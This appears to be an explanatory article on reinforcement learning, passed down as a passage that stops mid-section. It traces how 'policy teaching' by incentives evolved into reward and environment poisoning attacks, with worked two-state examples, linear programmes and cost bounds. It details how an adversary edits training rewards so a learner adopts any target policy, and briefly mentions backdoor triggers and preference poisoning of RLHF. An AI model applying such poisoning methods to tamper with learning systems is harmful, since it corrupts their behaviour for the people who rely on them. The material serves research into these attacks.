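# From policy teaching to environment poisoning: how an incentive-design problem became an attack model in reinforcement learning

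## Background: agents, rewards and a policy someone else wants

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts step by step and receives a numerical reward at each step. The agent may be a program or, in work closer to economics, a person. It settles on a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and it prefers policies that earn more reward. Anyone who can alter the rewards, or how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions, can therefore influence which policy the agent adopts.

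Policy teaching is the problem of changing an agent's rewards or environment so that the agent chooses a policy someone else wants. Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes, computer scientists at Harvard, worked on it from 2008, using teachers, parents and shops as examples. Environment poisoning is an attack in which an adversary changes the agent's rewards or environment during training so that it adopts a policy the adversary wants. Security researchers took it up in 2019 and 2020, and Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) used both terms in the title *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*.

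### Markov decision processes

Both groups describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) that gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving to state s′ afterwards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. An MDP also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step the agent waits for it.

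In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) explains that the discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process runs forever and gives early rewards more weight than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, the agent considers only its next reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 behaves as if it expected the process to last about ten steps.

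A policy π picks an action π(s) for each state. Its V-value, V(s), is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on. The Q-value, Q(s, a), allows for one departure: the agent takes action a now, whether or not π prescribes it, and follows π afterwards. The two fit together as follows, with the sum running over all possible next states:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), and V(s) = Q(s, π(s))

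A policy π is optimal if no other policy has a higher V-value in any state. To test this, it is enough to check departures from π in a single state. If Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, then no combination of departures can beat π either. An MDP with 20 states and 5 actions has about 95 trillion deterministic policies, but testing whether one of them is optimal takes only 80 comparisons (four alternative actions in each of 20 states). Rakhsha and colleagues prove a version of this result for their attack. Without it, the number of constraints they face would grow exponentially with the number of states.

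Every finite MDP has at least one optimal deterministic policy, but it can have several, and an agent may settle on any of them. Someone who wants a particular policy (the target policy) therefore needs it to be strictly better than the alternatives. Formulations in both literatures include a small margin, ε, for this reason.

Agents also differ in what they know. A planner knows the rewards and transition probabilities and computes an optimal policy from them. An online learner knows neither and must find a good policy from the rewards and states it encounters while acting. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, assume a planner, but the agent need not understand its own preferences or adjust immediately, as long as it behaves like a planner in the long run. Rakhsha and colleagues study attacks on both kinds of agent.

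### A two-state example

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates its attack on an MDP small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, A and B. In each state, the agent can stay, which earns a reward of 1, or move to the other state, which earns 0. Nothing is random, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent is a batch learner, which estimates the rewards and transitions from a fixed data set and then plans with those estimates. Here the data set has four records, one for each pair of state and action.

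An agent that always stays collects 1 at every step, which is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

If it moves once and stays from then on, it gives up the first reward and starts collecting one step late:

0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

So staying is optimal in both states. An agent that always moves earns no reward, so its policy has value 0. The table gives the Q-values under both policies.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q-value if the agent stays ever after | Q-value if the agent moves ever after |
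|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A | 10 | 1 |
| A | move | 0 | B | 9 | 0 |
| B | stay | 1 | B | 10 | 1 |
| B | move | 0 | A | 9 | 0 |

Suppose someone wants the agent to always move. This is the worst policy available, ten units below the best, but the gap that has to be closed to make it optimal is much smaller. Optimality depends on single departures from a policy, and in both columns of the table staying beats moving by only 1. An agent that always stays, or always moves, earns as much from A as from B, so the state it reaches after its first action doesn't affect its later rewards. A small change in rewards can therefore make even a very bad policy optimal.

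The rewards in this example are attached to state-action pairs, as the target policy requires. In their basic model, Zhang and Parkes attach rewards to states alone, and a footnote in the paper shows a limit of that choice using a two-state MDP with the same two actions. With state rewards only, staying in A is strictly better than moving only if A is worth more than B, while staying in B is strictly better only if B is worth more than A. These conditions contradict each other, so no such reward function makes "always stay" the unique best policy. Reversing the inequalities rules out "always move" in the same way. Rewards on state-action pairs avoid this problem, and Zhang and Parkes note that their results also apply to such rewards.

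A policy can also be scored by its average reward per step over an unlimited run, as Rakhsha and colleagues do. In the two-state example, this average is 1 for always staying and 0 for always moving. Their analysis assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, but an agent that always stays in A never visits B. The example fits better with the longer version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), which adds discounted rewards. For discounted rewards, the agent only needs some chance of starting in each state.

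### Who wants the other policy, and why

In policy teaching, a principal wants an agent to follow a particular policy. The principal is called an "interested party" in the original papers; the term "principal" comes from the economics of contracts, where a firm designs pay so that an employee's interests line up with its own. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, describe a teacher who hands out gold stars for correct answers, parents who allow more television if their child comes straight home from school, and a firm that offers discounts to get a customer to buy. Each can make the desired behaviour more rewarding, within limited means, but cannot impose it.

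Economists had long studied problems of this sort. As Zhang and Parkes describe it, principal-agent theory deals mainly with hidden actions, such as effort that an employer cannot see, and mostly with simpler environments and agents whose preferences the principal knows. In policy teaching, by contrast, the principal watches the agent act over many steps and often does not know what the agent values. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) study the case where the principal has fixed the desired policy in advance. If the agent's own rewards are known, a linear programme finds suitable incentives.

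An attacker also starts from a target policy. In Ma and colleagues' work, the attacker tries to make the learner adopt that policy while changing the rewards in the learner's data as little as possible. In Rakhsha and colleagues' work, the attacker keeps changes small to avoid detection and can also alter transitions, which is more natural in some settings. In inventory management, for example, market supply and demand determine the next state, so someone who can influence the market can influence the transitions without changing the rewards. With a conversational agent, the state is the history of the conversation, which whoever talks to the agent helps shape.

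Like the principal, the attacker does not choose the agent's actions. The agent under attack, usually called the victim, still maximises reward, but in an environment the attacker has tampered with.

### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished policy

Poisoning happens while an agent is learning, whereas a better-known family of attacks targets agents that are already deployed. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) make this distinction in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In a training-time attack, the adversary tries to get the agent to learn a target policy instead of the optimal one. In a test-time attack, the adversary tries to make the agent perform badly, usually by tampering with what it observes.

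Ma and colleagues illustrate the test-time case with the video game Pong. An attacker changes some pixels in the game image so that the agent perceives state s′ when the true state is s. The agent then plays π(s′), which might be "down" when π(s) is "up". The attack does not change the policy π. A robot with a camera can be attacked in the same way, by adding noise to the image.

In the two-state example, an attacker who edits the rewards during training can get the agent to learn to move. An attacker who waits until the agent has learned to stay, and then makes A look like B, achieves nothing, because the policy is to stay in both states. A test-time attack needs some input to which the policy already responds with the wrong action. Neural networks that read camera images tend to have many such inputs, but a policy stored as a two-row table may have none.

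A practical advantage of poisoning is that the bad policy stays in place after the attacker has left, at least until the agent learns again from clean rewards. A serious drawback is that the attacker needs access to training. Andam and colleagues point out that interfering with training is not always feasible, and they consider the multi-agent systems they study arguably more vulnerable once deployed.

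Attackers can also corrupt training without changing rewards or transitions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also lists action poisoning, in which the attacker replaces the agent's action before it takes effect. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) includes backdoor attacks as a separate category, in which the attacker plants a response during training and later activates it with a trigger. Changes to rewards and transitions are the ones that invite comparison with policy teaching, because a principal can make them too.

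### Measuring the size of a change

A principal who pays incentives can measure their cost by what the agent receives. An attacker who edits numbers in a data set pays nobody, so the poisoning papers measure the overall size of the edits with a norm, which condenses a list of changes into one number.

Suppose an attacker changes three rewards by 2, −1 and 2. The ℓ1 norm of these changes is the sum of their absolute values, 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 2. In general, the ℓp norm of changes x₁, x₂, … is (|x₁|^p + |x₂|^p + …)^(1/p), and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows.

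The attacker's choice of norm affects which attacks count as small. If the attacker had instead changed a single reward by 5 and left the other two alone, all of these norms would give 5. Under ℓ1 the two attacks are the same size, while under ℓ∞ the single-reward attack is two and a half times as large.

The papers define the list of changes differently. Ma and colleagues list one change for each record in the training data. Rakhsha and colleagues list one for each state-action pair when attacking a planner, and one for each time step when attacking an online learner. In the two-state example, the four records match the four state-action pairs, so the first two lists have the same number of entries.

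Suppose a principal and an attacker both want the agent in this example to always move. Each has to change the environment so that moving is better than staying in both A and B, and leave the choice to the agent. Rakhsha and colleagues describe poisoning as mathematically equivalent to machine teaching, the study of how to design training material that leads a learner to a chosen result, with the adversary as the teacher. Does that equivalence extend to the principal with the gold stars, or do the principal and the attacker have different problems to solve even though they want the same policy from the same agent?

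## Policy teaching as an incentive problem, 2008 to 2010

The principal's version of the problem is eleven years older than the attacker's, and its first examples were about people. Zhang and Parkes considered teachers, parents, an online retailer that wants customers to write reviews, and a website that wants users to contribute content. People may fail to do what a principal wants for several reasons. For example, a student who never answers in class may not care about the answer, not know how to find it, or never get the chance to speak, and a teacher can address each of these.

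In 2003, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied how an outsider could influence the players of a game by promising them money. Zhang and Parkes point out that this outsider could promise unlimited amounts and that the players moved only once. By contrast, a parent who wants a child to come straight home has a small budget, and the child makes many decisions along the way.

### The linear programme

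Suppose the principal has chosen a target policy π and knows the agent's MDP, including its rewards. Zhang and Parkes let the principal add an incentive Δ(s) to the agent's reward in each state s. Rewards in their basic model depend only on the state, so the agent now receives R(s) + Δ(s). The principal looks for the smallest incentives that make π the agent's unique best policy. This is a linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard software solves it quickly.

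What the principal minimises is its expected spending. Let C(s) be the discounted incentives that the agent can expect to collect if it starts in s and follows π:

C(s) = Δ(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · C(s′)

The programme minimises C(start), where "start" is the state in which the agent begins.

The agent cares about its own rewards and the incentives together. To the agent, the target policy is worth

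V(s) = R(s) + Δ(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

For π to be optimal, no single departure from it may pay. An agent that takes some other action a in state s still receives R(s) + Δ(s), so only the next state differs. The inducement constraint, which makes the target policy optimal in the changed environment, is therefore

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ≥ ε

for every state s and every action a other than π(s). With ε = 0, these inequalities describe all the reward functions under which π is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived them in 2000 for inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Zhang and Parkes start from behaviour that the agent does not yet show and look for rewards that would produce it. A positive ε rules out ties. (The inequality leaves out a factor of γ, so the gap between the Q-values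 is at least γε.)

Two further conditions restrict the principal:

C(start) ≤ D and Δ(s) ≥ 0 for every state s

D limits spending, and the other condition forbids punishments. Zhang and Parkes call incentives that satisfy both "admissible", and say their methods would work with other definitions. If the programme has no solution, no admissible incentives can induce π with margin ε.

Everything here is linear because the principal has fixed the target policy π in advance. The transition probabilities under π are therefore known numbers, and V and C are weighted sums of the rewards and incentives.

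### What the agent has to be like

Zhang and Parkes state seven assumptions. Some are technical: the MDP has finitely many states and actions, and its rewards are bounded. The principal also has to observe the agent's policy, and the agent has to be a planner. The remaining assumptions concern how the agent responds to incentives:

- It plans on R + Δ. An incentive counts in the same units as the agent's own rewards and simply adds to them.
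- Its preferences persist, so R stays the same throughout.
- It is myopic about the principal. It responds to the incentives now on offer and ignores how its behaviour might affect later offers.

A child who notices that dawdling leads to more generous television rules is not myopic in this sense. Zhang and Parkes concede that the assumptions of planning, persistence and myopia are all hard to satisfy, but argue that mild violations do little harm. They also report that a forward-looking agent may misrepresent its preferences, and that a simple teaching rule still works if the agent is patient enough and the target is within the principal's means. *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2011) later dropped the assumption of persistent preferences, for cases such as a student who tries checking answers and finds it takes too long.

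Because the agent plans on R + Δ, the principal must know how large the agent's rewards are as well as which outcomes the agent prefers. Five dollars off the price of a car, for example, is too little to change many buyers' decisions. Principals rarely know the agent's rewards, and much of the work from 2008 and 2009 is about how to infer them from the agent's responses to trial incentives.

### Paying the agent to move

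In the two-state example, staying earns 1, moving earns 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. The principal wants the agent to always move.

Payments attached only to states fail, just as rewards on states alone do. The agent collects a state's payment whether it stays or moves, so the payment cancels out of the comparison. If V(A) and V(B) are the values of always moving, payments included, then moving is strictly better in both states only if

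0.9 · V(B) > 1 + 0.9 · V(A)

0.9 · V(A) > 1 + 0.9 · V(B)

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 2, which is impossible, so state payments of any size can't produce even a tie. A payment in B gives the agent a reason to go there but also to stay.

Payments for actions do work. If the principal pays x for every move, always moving is worth x / (1 − 0.9) = 10x. Staying once and then always moving is worth 1 + 9x, so moving is better by x − 1. If the Q-value of moving must exceed that of staying by 1, the principal has to pay 2 per move. The principal then spends a discounted total of 20, and the agent's value rises from 10 to 20.

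The principal can split the payments differently but cannot spend less than 20 in total. Staying once in A is worth 1 + 0.9 · V(A), so moving is better by 0.1 · V(A) − 1, which reaches 1 only when V(A) is 20. Moving earns nothing by itself, so all 20 must come from the principal. If the agent starts in A, for example, the principal could pay nothing for leaving A and about 4.2 for leaving B, but would still spend 20.

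The ban on punishments ensures that the agent's optimal value cannot fall. An agent that keeps its old best policy still earns everything it earned before, plus incentives that are never negative, and its best policy in the changed environment is worth at least as much.

This also sets a minimum on what the principal must pay. The agent has to end up with at least its old value, so the principal must make up the difference between that value and what the target policy earns by itself. Here the difference is 10 − 0 = 10, and the principal's payment approaches 10 as the margin shrinks to zero. If the principal could fine the agent for staying, it could get the same policy without paying anything.

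The guarantee applies to the agent's own rewards and the incentives combined. In the example, the agent's own rewards fall from 10 to 0, which is still a good trade for someone who values the payments as the model assumes.

A website usually has to offer every visitor the same incentives. Dufton and Larson (2009), in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, extended the linear programme to this case, with many agents who share an environment without interacting. The agents have different rewards but the same transition probabilities, so for a given state and action, their inequalities put the same weights on the incentives and differ only in the minimum that the weighted sum must reach. The principal can keep only the most demanding inequality for each state and action, so the programme stays the same size however many agents there are.

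Suppose a second agent joins the two-state example and earns 3 for staying. The principal now has to pay both agents 4 per move, even though the first would have moved for 2. With a spending limit of 30 per agent, the principal could not teach both. In such cases, Dufton and Larson look for the largest group that a single set of incentives can teach, but their basic method tests subsets of agents one at a time, which soon becomes impractical.

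### When the principal knows what it values but not which policy to ask for

In value-based policy teaching, Zhang and Parkes give the principal its own reward function, G(s), instead of a target policy, because the principal may like many policies without knowing which ones its limited incentives can bring about. The principal looks for admissible incentives under which the agent's best policy has the highest value under G.

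This problem is much harder. Zhang and Parkes prove that it is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case. Their proof turns the knapsack problem into a policy teaching problem. The knapsack problem is to choose, from items that each have a weight and a value, the most valuable set that fits within a weight limit.

The agent in the construction considers the items one at a time and can take or leave each. Taking an item gives the agent a negative reward equal to the item's weight and gives the principal a positive reward equal to its value. These rewards grow at each step to cancel the discounting. Without incentives, the agent takes nothing. To get it to take an item, the principal has to offer an incentive equal to the item's weight, so the total incentive equals the total weight taken, and the limit on incentives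 is the weight limit of the knapsack. A principal that could always find the best incentives could therefore solve every knapsack problem.

Suppose the weight limit is 10 and there are three items, one with weight 6 and value 10, and two with weight 5 and value 7 each. The first item has the most value, both in total and per unit of weight, but it leaves no room for another. The best choice is the other two, which are worth 14 together. This is easy to see with three items, but with n items there are 2ⁿ possible sets. If the principal had named the items in advance, it would only have had to add up their weights.

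Zhang and Parkes solve value-based problems with a mixed integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every state and action, a variable X is 1 if the agent's new policy takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. The programme requires V(s) to equal Q(s, a) when X is 1. A large constant added to one side of an inequality removes this condition when X is 0. Solving the programme determines the incentives and the policy together.

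They tested the method on a simulated child walking home from school across a grid. The child likes the park and likes getting home, while the parents want the child home, preferably without a stop at the park. The spending limit usually ruled out the parents' first choice but allowed their second, a visit to the park followed by the walk home. On a 2008 desktop computer, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and those with 20 states took four to seven minutes. Solving time appeared to grow exponentially.

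Later work found cases of this problem that are easier to approximate. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) again uses a knapsack argument to show that the problem is NP-hard, then gives efficient algorithms for two kinds of MDP. In the first kind, the states form a tree, so each state can be reached directly from at most one other. With a budget slightly above B, the algorithm for this kind does at least as well as the best possible incentives with a budget of B. The second kind has deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps.

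Ben-Porat and colleagues also explain that gradual adjustment is a poor way to look for incentives, because two almost identical sets of bonuses can have very different results for the principal. In the two-state example, the agent stays forever if the bonus is 0.99 per move but moves forever if it is 1.01. Unlike Zhang and Parkes's budget, theirs limits the sum of all bonuses on offer, whether or not the agent collects them, though they say their methods also work with a limit on what the principal actually pays.

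Zhang and colleagues extended the linear-programming approach to partial target policies, where the principal specifies the agent's behaviour only in some states. This approach falls between specifying a complete target policy and stating only what the principal values.

### Environment design

A principal can change more than incentives. For example, a shop can move its shelves, and a website can move its links. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009), Zhang, Chen and Parkes put policy teaching into a more general framework. The table shows the framework's components for the paper's own example, a website, and for the two-state example.

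| Component | Website | Two-state example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The site | States, transitions and any payments |
| Agent model | The user's preferences and free time; the user does whatever is most useful to them | The agent's own rewards; it plans optimally |
| Environment change | Adding, removing or moving parts of the interface | A payment for each move |
| Admissibility condition | Stay within the template and keep the main parts | Stay within the spending limit and never punish |
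| Transition function | How a change alters the interface | Payments add to rewards |
| Goal function | The value of the user's visits and contributions | Always moving, as cheaply as possible |

The goal function can depend on the agent's decisions and the cost of the change. It can also depend on the agent's preferences, since the designer may want the agent to do well. The framework does not require such altruism, and Dufton and Larson explicitly assume that the principal does not care how much utility the agents get.

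Zhang and colleagues work out in detail the case of an agent that solves a linear programme, such as a firm that chooses the cheapest way to meet its orders. The principal can change some of the agent's costs. Admissibility sets a lower and an upper bound on each change, and the principal may be able to raise costs as well as cut them. The general framework therefore does not require the ban on punishments or the guarantee that the ban gives the agent.

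Zhang and colleagues note that a principal with one target decision in mind can also minimise the size of its cost changes, measured by the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, and the problem remains a linear programme. This objective is already very close to an attacker's, although the agent in their work does not act in an MDP.

They treat the problem as inverse optimisation, which means finding the inputs that would make a given answer optimal. If the agent has several equally good decisions, they assume that it picks the one the principal likes least, so the principal cannot rely on ties going its way. Ben-Porat and colleagues instead assume that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. This makes their incentives slightly smaller, but the principal would have to add a little to each one to be sure of the result.

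### Changing the dynamics and leaving the rewards alone

Zhang and Parkes had suggested that a principal could also change the transitions, but warned that working out which environments induce a given policy might take a lot of computation. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, but transition probabilities multiply from one step to the next, so the problem is no longer linear when the principal can change them.

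*Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) took up this case. Its example is a child learning to ride a bicycle. Safety wheels help because they change what happens when the child leans too far, and the parent can raise them gradually. Watching a parent ride or being promised sweets helps little. Rabinovich and colleagues call this approach behaviour cultivation. The principal, whom they call the teacher, changes the transition probabilities while the agent is still working out its policy, and leaves the rewards unchanged.

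No money changes hands, so the teacher needs another measure of cost. The one they chose builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution p is from another distribution q:

Σ p · log(p / q)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a step uphill normally succeeds with probability 0.9 and the teacher lowers this to 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.1), or about 0.51. The Kullback-Leibler rate extends this to a process that runs forever by averaging the divergences over states and actions, weighted by how often they occur in the long run.

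Rabinovich and colleagues compare the process produced by the agent's current policy in the altered environment with the teacher's ideal, in which the agent follows the target policy in the unaltered environment. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the cost splits into two parts, one from the teacher's changes to the transitions and the other from the agent's remaining deviations from the target policy. The teacher minimises the total over all rounds of the agent's learning, so it may accept an imperfect copy of the target policy, whereas the linear programme treats the target as a strict requirement.

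In their main experiment, an agent crosses a hilly four-by-four grid to reach a target cell. Steps uphill often fail, and steps downhill may overshoot. The agent uses policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It found the shortest route in four rounds alone and in three with the teacher's help. The teacher then tried to get it to keep to the edge, which was not the best route on the original terrain. The teacher succeeded in four rounds, but its total cost rose from 2.15 to 7.17. The changed transitions amounted to a hole in the middle of the grid, which the agent avoided because it would have been hard to leave.

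In a smaller experiment, Rabinovich and colleagues had the agent go round a two-by-two grid in a circle. They say that changing rewards cannot achieve this. That is true if rewards are attached to states, because each cell would have to be worth more than the one before it, which is impossible in a circle, but rewards attached to state-action pairs do not have this limit.

Changing only the transitions also has limits. In the two-state example, it can never induce the agent to always move. Moving earns 0 in both states, so a policy of always moving is worth 0 wherever the moves lead, while an agent that stays once earns 1.

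Zhang and Parkes's agents know about the incentives they respond to, but Rabinovich and colleagues assume that the agent is unaware of the teacher's actions and treats each altered environment as if it were permanent. Their agent is also not protected by a ban on punishments. A teacher can make a detour attractive by digging a hole in the agent's preferred route, and the best that the agent can achieve may well be less than before.

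## Policy poisoning in 2019 and 2020: the same constraint with a new objective

The principal in the 2008 work chose incentives based on what they would cost once the agent collected them. The attacker studied by Ma and colleagues instead edits the rewards in a data set before the learner reads it. Each record gives a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The attacker can raise or lower any reward by any amount, but leaves the states and actions unchanged. The attacker has the original data and knows how the learner will process it.

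### From two levels to one

Call the original list of rewards r⁰ and the poisoned list r. The attacker minimises the norm of r − r⁰ under two conditions:

- R̂ is the reward function that the learner estimates from r.
- The target policy π is the learner's only optimal policy, given R̂ and the estimated transitions P̂.

This is a bi-level problem, because each condition contains its own optimisation. To test a candidate attack, the attacker must work out what the learner would estimate and which policy it would then choose. Bi-level problems are often hard, but here both conditions reduce to linear equations and inequalities.

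The learner estimates R̂(s, a) by least squares, which for a finite table of states and actions means averaging the rewards recorded for each state-action pair. It estimates the transitions by counting how often each next state followed each pair. The attacker doesn't change the next states, so P̂ is known and fixed. Every pair has to appear in the data at least once, or the learner would have no rewards to average for it.

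The second condition requires Q(s, π(s)) to exceed Q(s, a) for every other action a. With a strict inequality, however, there is no cheapest attack. Suppose that in the two-state example the attacker lowers both rewards for staying by x and raises both rewards for moving by x. Moving now beats staying by 2x − 1, so any x above 0.5 works, and there is always a slightly smaller x that works too. Ma and colleagues therefore require a margin:

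Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

They call the set of Q-functions that satisfy these inequalities the ε-robust target Q polytope. A polytope is a region with flat sides, like a polygon in two dimensions.

One more equation links the Q-values to the estimated rewards:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π(s′))

For an optimal policy, this equation would normally contain the highest Q-value in s′, and a maximum is not linear. But the margin already makes π(s′) the best action there, so the attacker can write Q(s′, π(s′)) instead. The result is a convex programme, which standard software can solve without getting stuck at a local optimum.

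When rewards depend only on the state, the margin condition is the same as the 2008 inducement constraint, apart from a factor of γ. Zhang and Parkes had already put the margin on Q-values in their mixed integer programme for value-based policy teaching, as Ma and colleagues later did.

### Why an attack on rewards always exists

Ma and colleagues prove that their programme has a solution for every target policy. The trick is to choose the Q-values first and work back to the rewards. Let Q be ε for the target action in each state and 0 for every other action, which satisfies the margin exactly. Every state is then worth ε, so the next state always contributes γε, wherever the agent lands. Subtracting this from the Q-values gives the rewards:

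- (1 − γ)ε for target actions
- −γε for non-target actions

In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, moving earns 0.1 and staying earns −0.9. An agent that always moves gets a discounted return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. If it stays once and then always moves, it gets −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.

These rewards don't depend on the original ones, so they prove that an attack exists but aren't a particularly good attack themselves. Their ℓ2 cost here is about 2.69, compared with 2 for the best attack.

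Zhang and Parkes had made the same point in a footnote eleven years earlier. They wrote that if rewards can depend on actions, one can support any policy by giving equal positive rewards to the actions it prescribes and nothing to the others. With a reward of ε, this is Ma and colleagues' construction with γε added to every reward, which raises the value of every policy equally. A principal who can pay for actions and has enough money can therefore also teach any policy.

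### How much the attack costs

The attacker can estimate the cost before solving the programme. Let Q⁰ be the optimal Q-values the learner would compute from clean data. In each state, the target action's shortfall is the highest Q⁰ of any non-target action, minus the Q⁰ of the target action, plus the margin ε. Δ(ε) is the largest shortfall across all states, or zero if all are negative, and it measures the target policy's initial disadvantage. In the two-state example, staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has 9, so Δ(1) = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2.

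If the data has T records, with at least m for every state-action pair, and the attacker measures cost with an ℓp norm, then

½ · (1 − γ) · Δ(ε) · m^(1/p) ≤ cost ≤ ½ · (1 + γ) · Δ(ε) · T^(1/p)

The upper bound comes from a simple attack that raises the Q-values of all target actions by Δ(ε)/2 and lowers those of all other actions by the same amount. A reward is a Q-value minus γ times the expected value of the next state. The Q-value and the expected next-state value each change by at most Δ(ε)/2, so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ)Δ(ε)/2.

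For the lower bound, Ma and colleagues observe that any successful attack must move some Q-value by at least Δ(ε)/2. A small reward change can have a large effect on Q-values because the agent may collect the changed reward repeatedly, but the effect is at most 1 / (1 − γ) times the largest reward change. Some reward must therefore change by at least (1 − γ)Δ(ε)/2.

For the two-state example, with four records and the ℓ2 norm, the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. Ma and colleagues' programme finds an attack with a cost of 2, which changes the reward for staying from 1 to 0 and for moving from 0 to 1. When they ran the learner on the poisoned data, it chose to move, with Q-values of 10 for moving and 9 for staying.

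One can check this attack by hand. If the attacker lowers the reward for staying by x and raises the reward for moving by y, moving beats staying by x + y − 1. A margin of 1 requires x + y = 2, and the ℓ2 norm is smallest when x = y = 1. All four rewards then change by 1, so the norm is √4 = 2. Half of this is due to the margin. For a margin of ε the norm is 1 + ε, so a margin of 0.1 would require only 1.1.

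The wide gap between the bounds on the attack cost is mostly due to discounting. With γ = 0.9, the factor 1 + γ is 19 times 1 − γ, and the gap can be very wide when γ is close to 1. The bounds have to cover both MDPs in which a reward change affects many later steps and MDPs in which it barely matters.

The size of the attack, measured by the norm of the reward changes, also depends on the amount of data. Because the learner averages, an attacker who wants to change the estimated reward for a state-action pair by 1 has to change the recorded rewards for that pair by 1 on average. Ma and colleagues show that no other way of doing this gives a smaller norm than shifting all of them equally. With 100 copies of each record in the two-state example, the attacker would change 400 rewards by 1 each, and the ℓ2 norm would rise from 2 to 20.

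Two reward changes of the same size can have different effects on the policy. Ma and colleagues compare their attack with reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. In the two-state example, their shaped rewards are 0 for staying and −1 for moving. Shaping changes all four rewards by 1, as much as the attack does, but it lowers all of them, so staying still earns 1 more than moving. The learner reached its final Q-values after one round of computation and continued to stay.

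### Two grid worlds and a vehicle

Ma and colleagues also tested the attack on two grid worlds, using one record for each state-action pair, a margin of 0.1 and the ℓ2 norm. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 2 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering an ordinary cell and −10 for entering a grey cell. The agent's best route avoids two grey cells, but the attacker wants it to take the shorter path through them. The attack succeeded with a change to the rewards whose norm was 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards.

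Much of this attack changes what the agent earns after it reaches the goal. In the original grid, an agent that reaches the goal stays there forever and earns nothing more. The attacker adds 2.139 to the reward for one action at the goal, and the agent can repeat that action forever. Reaching the goal early is now worth more, because each step of delay discounts these repeated rewards. The attack also raises rewards along the desired path and lowers them along the old one, with larger changes near the start.

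The second grid has two goals, worth 1 and 2, and each step subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. Without the attack, the agent goes to the nearer goal, although it is worth less. The attacker sends it to the farther one by changing the rewards by 0.38 in norm, compared with a norm of 11.09 for the original rewards.

Comparing an attack with the norm of the original rewards gives only a rough sense of its size. In the two-state example the norm is √2 (about 1.41), so the attack is larger than the rewards. Adding 10 to all four rewards would raise the norm to about 21 without changing the ranking of the policies or the size of the attack. In the grid worlds, the edits are small relative to the original rewards, but the ratios depend partly on the baseline of those rewards.

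The last test involves a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with continuous states. The next state is a linear function of the present state and the control, plus noise. The agent pays a quadratic loss, which grows with the square of the distance from where it should be and with the effort it uses. A learner that estimates both from data ends up with a policy of the form

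control = K · state + k

where K is a matrix and k a fixed vector.

The guarantee that every target is reachable does not carry over to this learner. The attacker can only target a linear policy that is optimal under some permissible loss. Ma and colleagues ensure this by giving the attacker its own loss function and using the optimal policy under that loss as the target. The learner's estimate of the loss must also satisfy conditions that make the attack problem hard to solve. Ma and colleagues tighten the problem's constraints to make it convex, which may make the attack somewhat larger than necessary.

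The simulated vehicle starts at position (1, 1). A learner trained on clean data drives it to the origin, but the attacker wants it to stop near (0, 1). The training data consists of 400 time steps under random controls. The attack changed the rewards by 0.73 in Euclidean norm, compared with a norm of 112.94 for the original rewards, and the learner adopted the target policy. If the changes were spread evenly, each reward would change by about 0.04, compared with a typical reward size of about 5.6.

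The attacker's aim in this test was fairly modest. The clean and target policies have almost the same matrix K and differ mainly in the fixed vector k, so the vehicle responds to its position and speed much as before but heads for a different point.

### Average rewards and single departures

Rakhsha and colleagues moved the attack from the data set to the environment. Their attacker knows the original MDP and changes its rewards or transitions before the agent plans, but doesn't need to know the agent's planning algorithm. The agent maximises its average reward per step, an objective that Rakhsha and colleagues argue suits tasks that repeat without end, such as managing an inventory.

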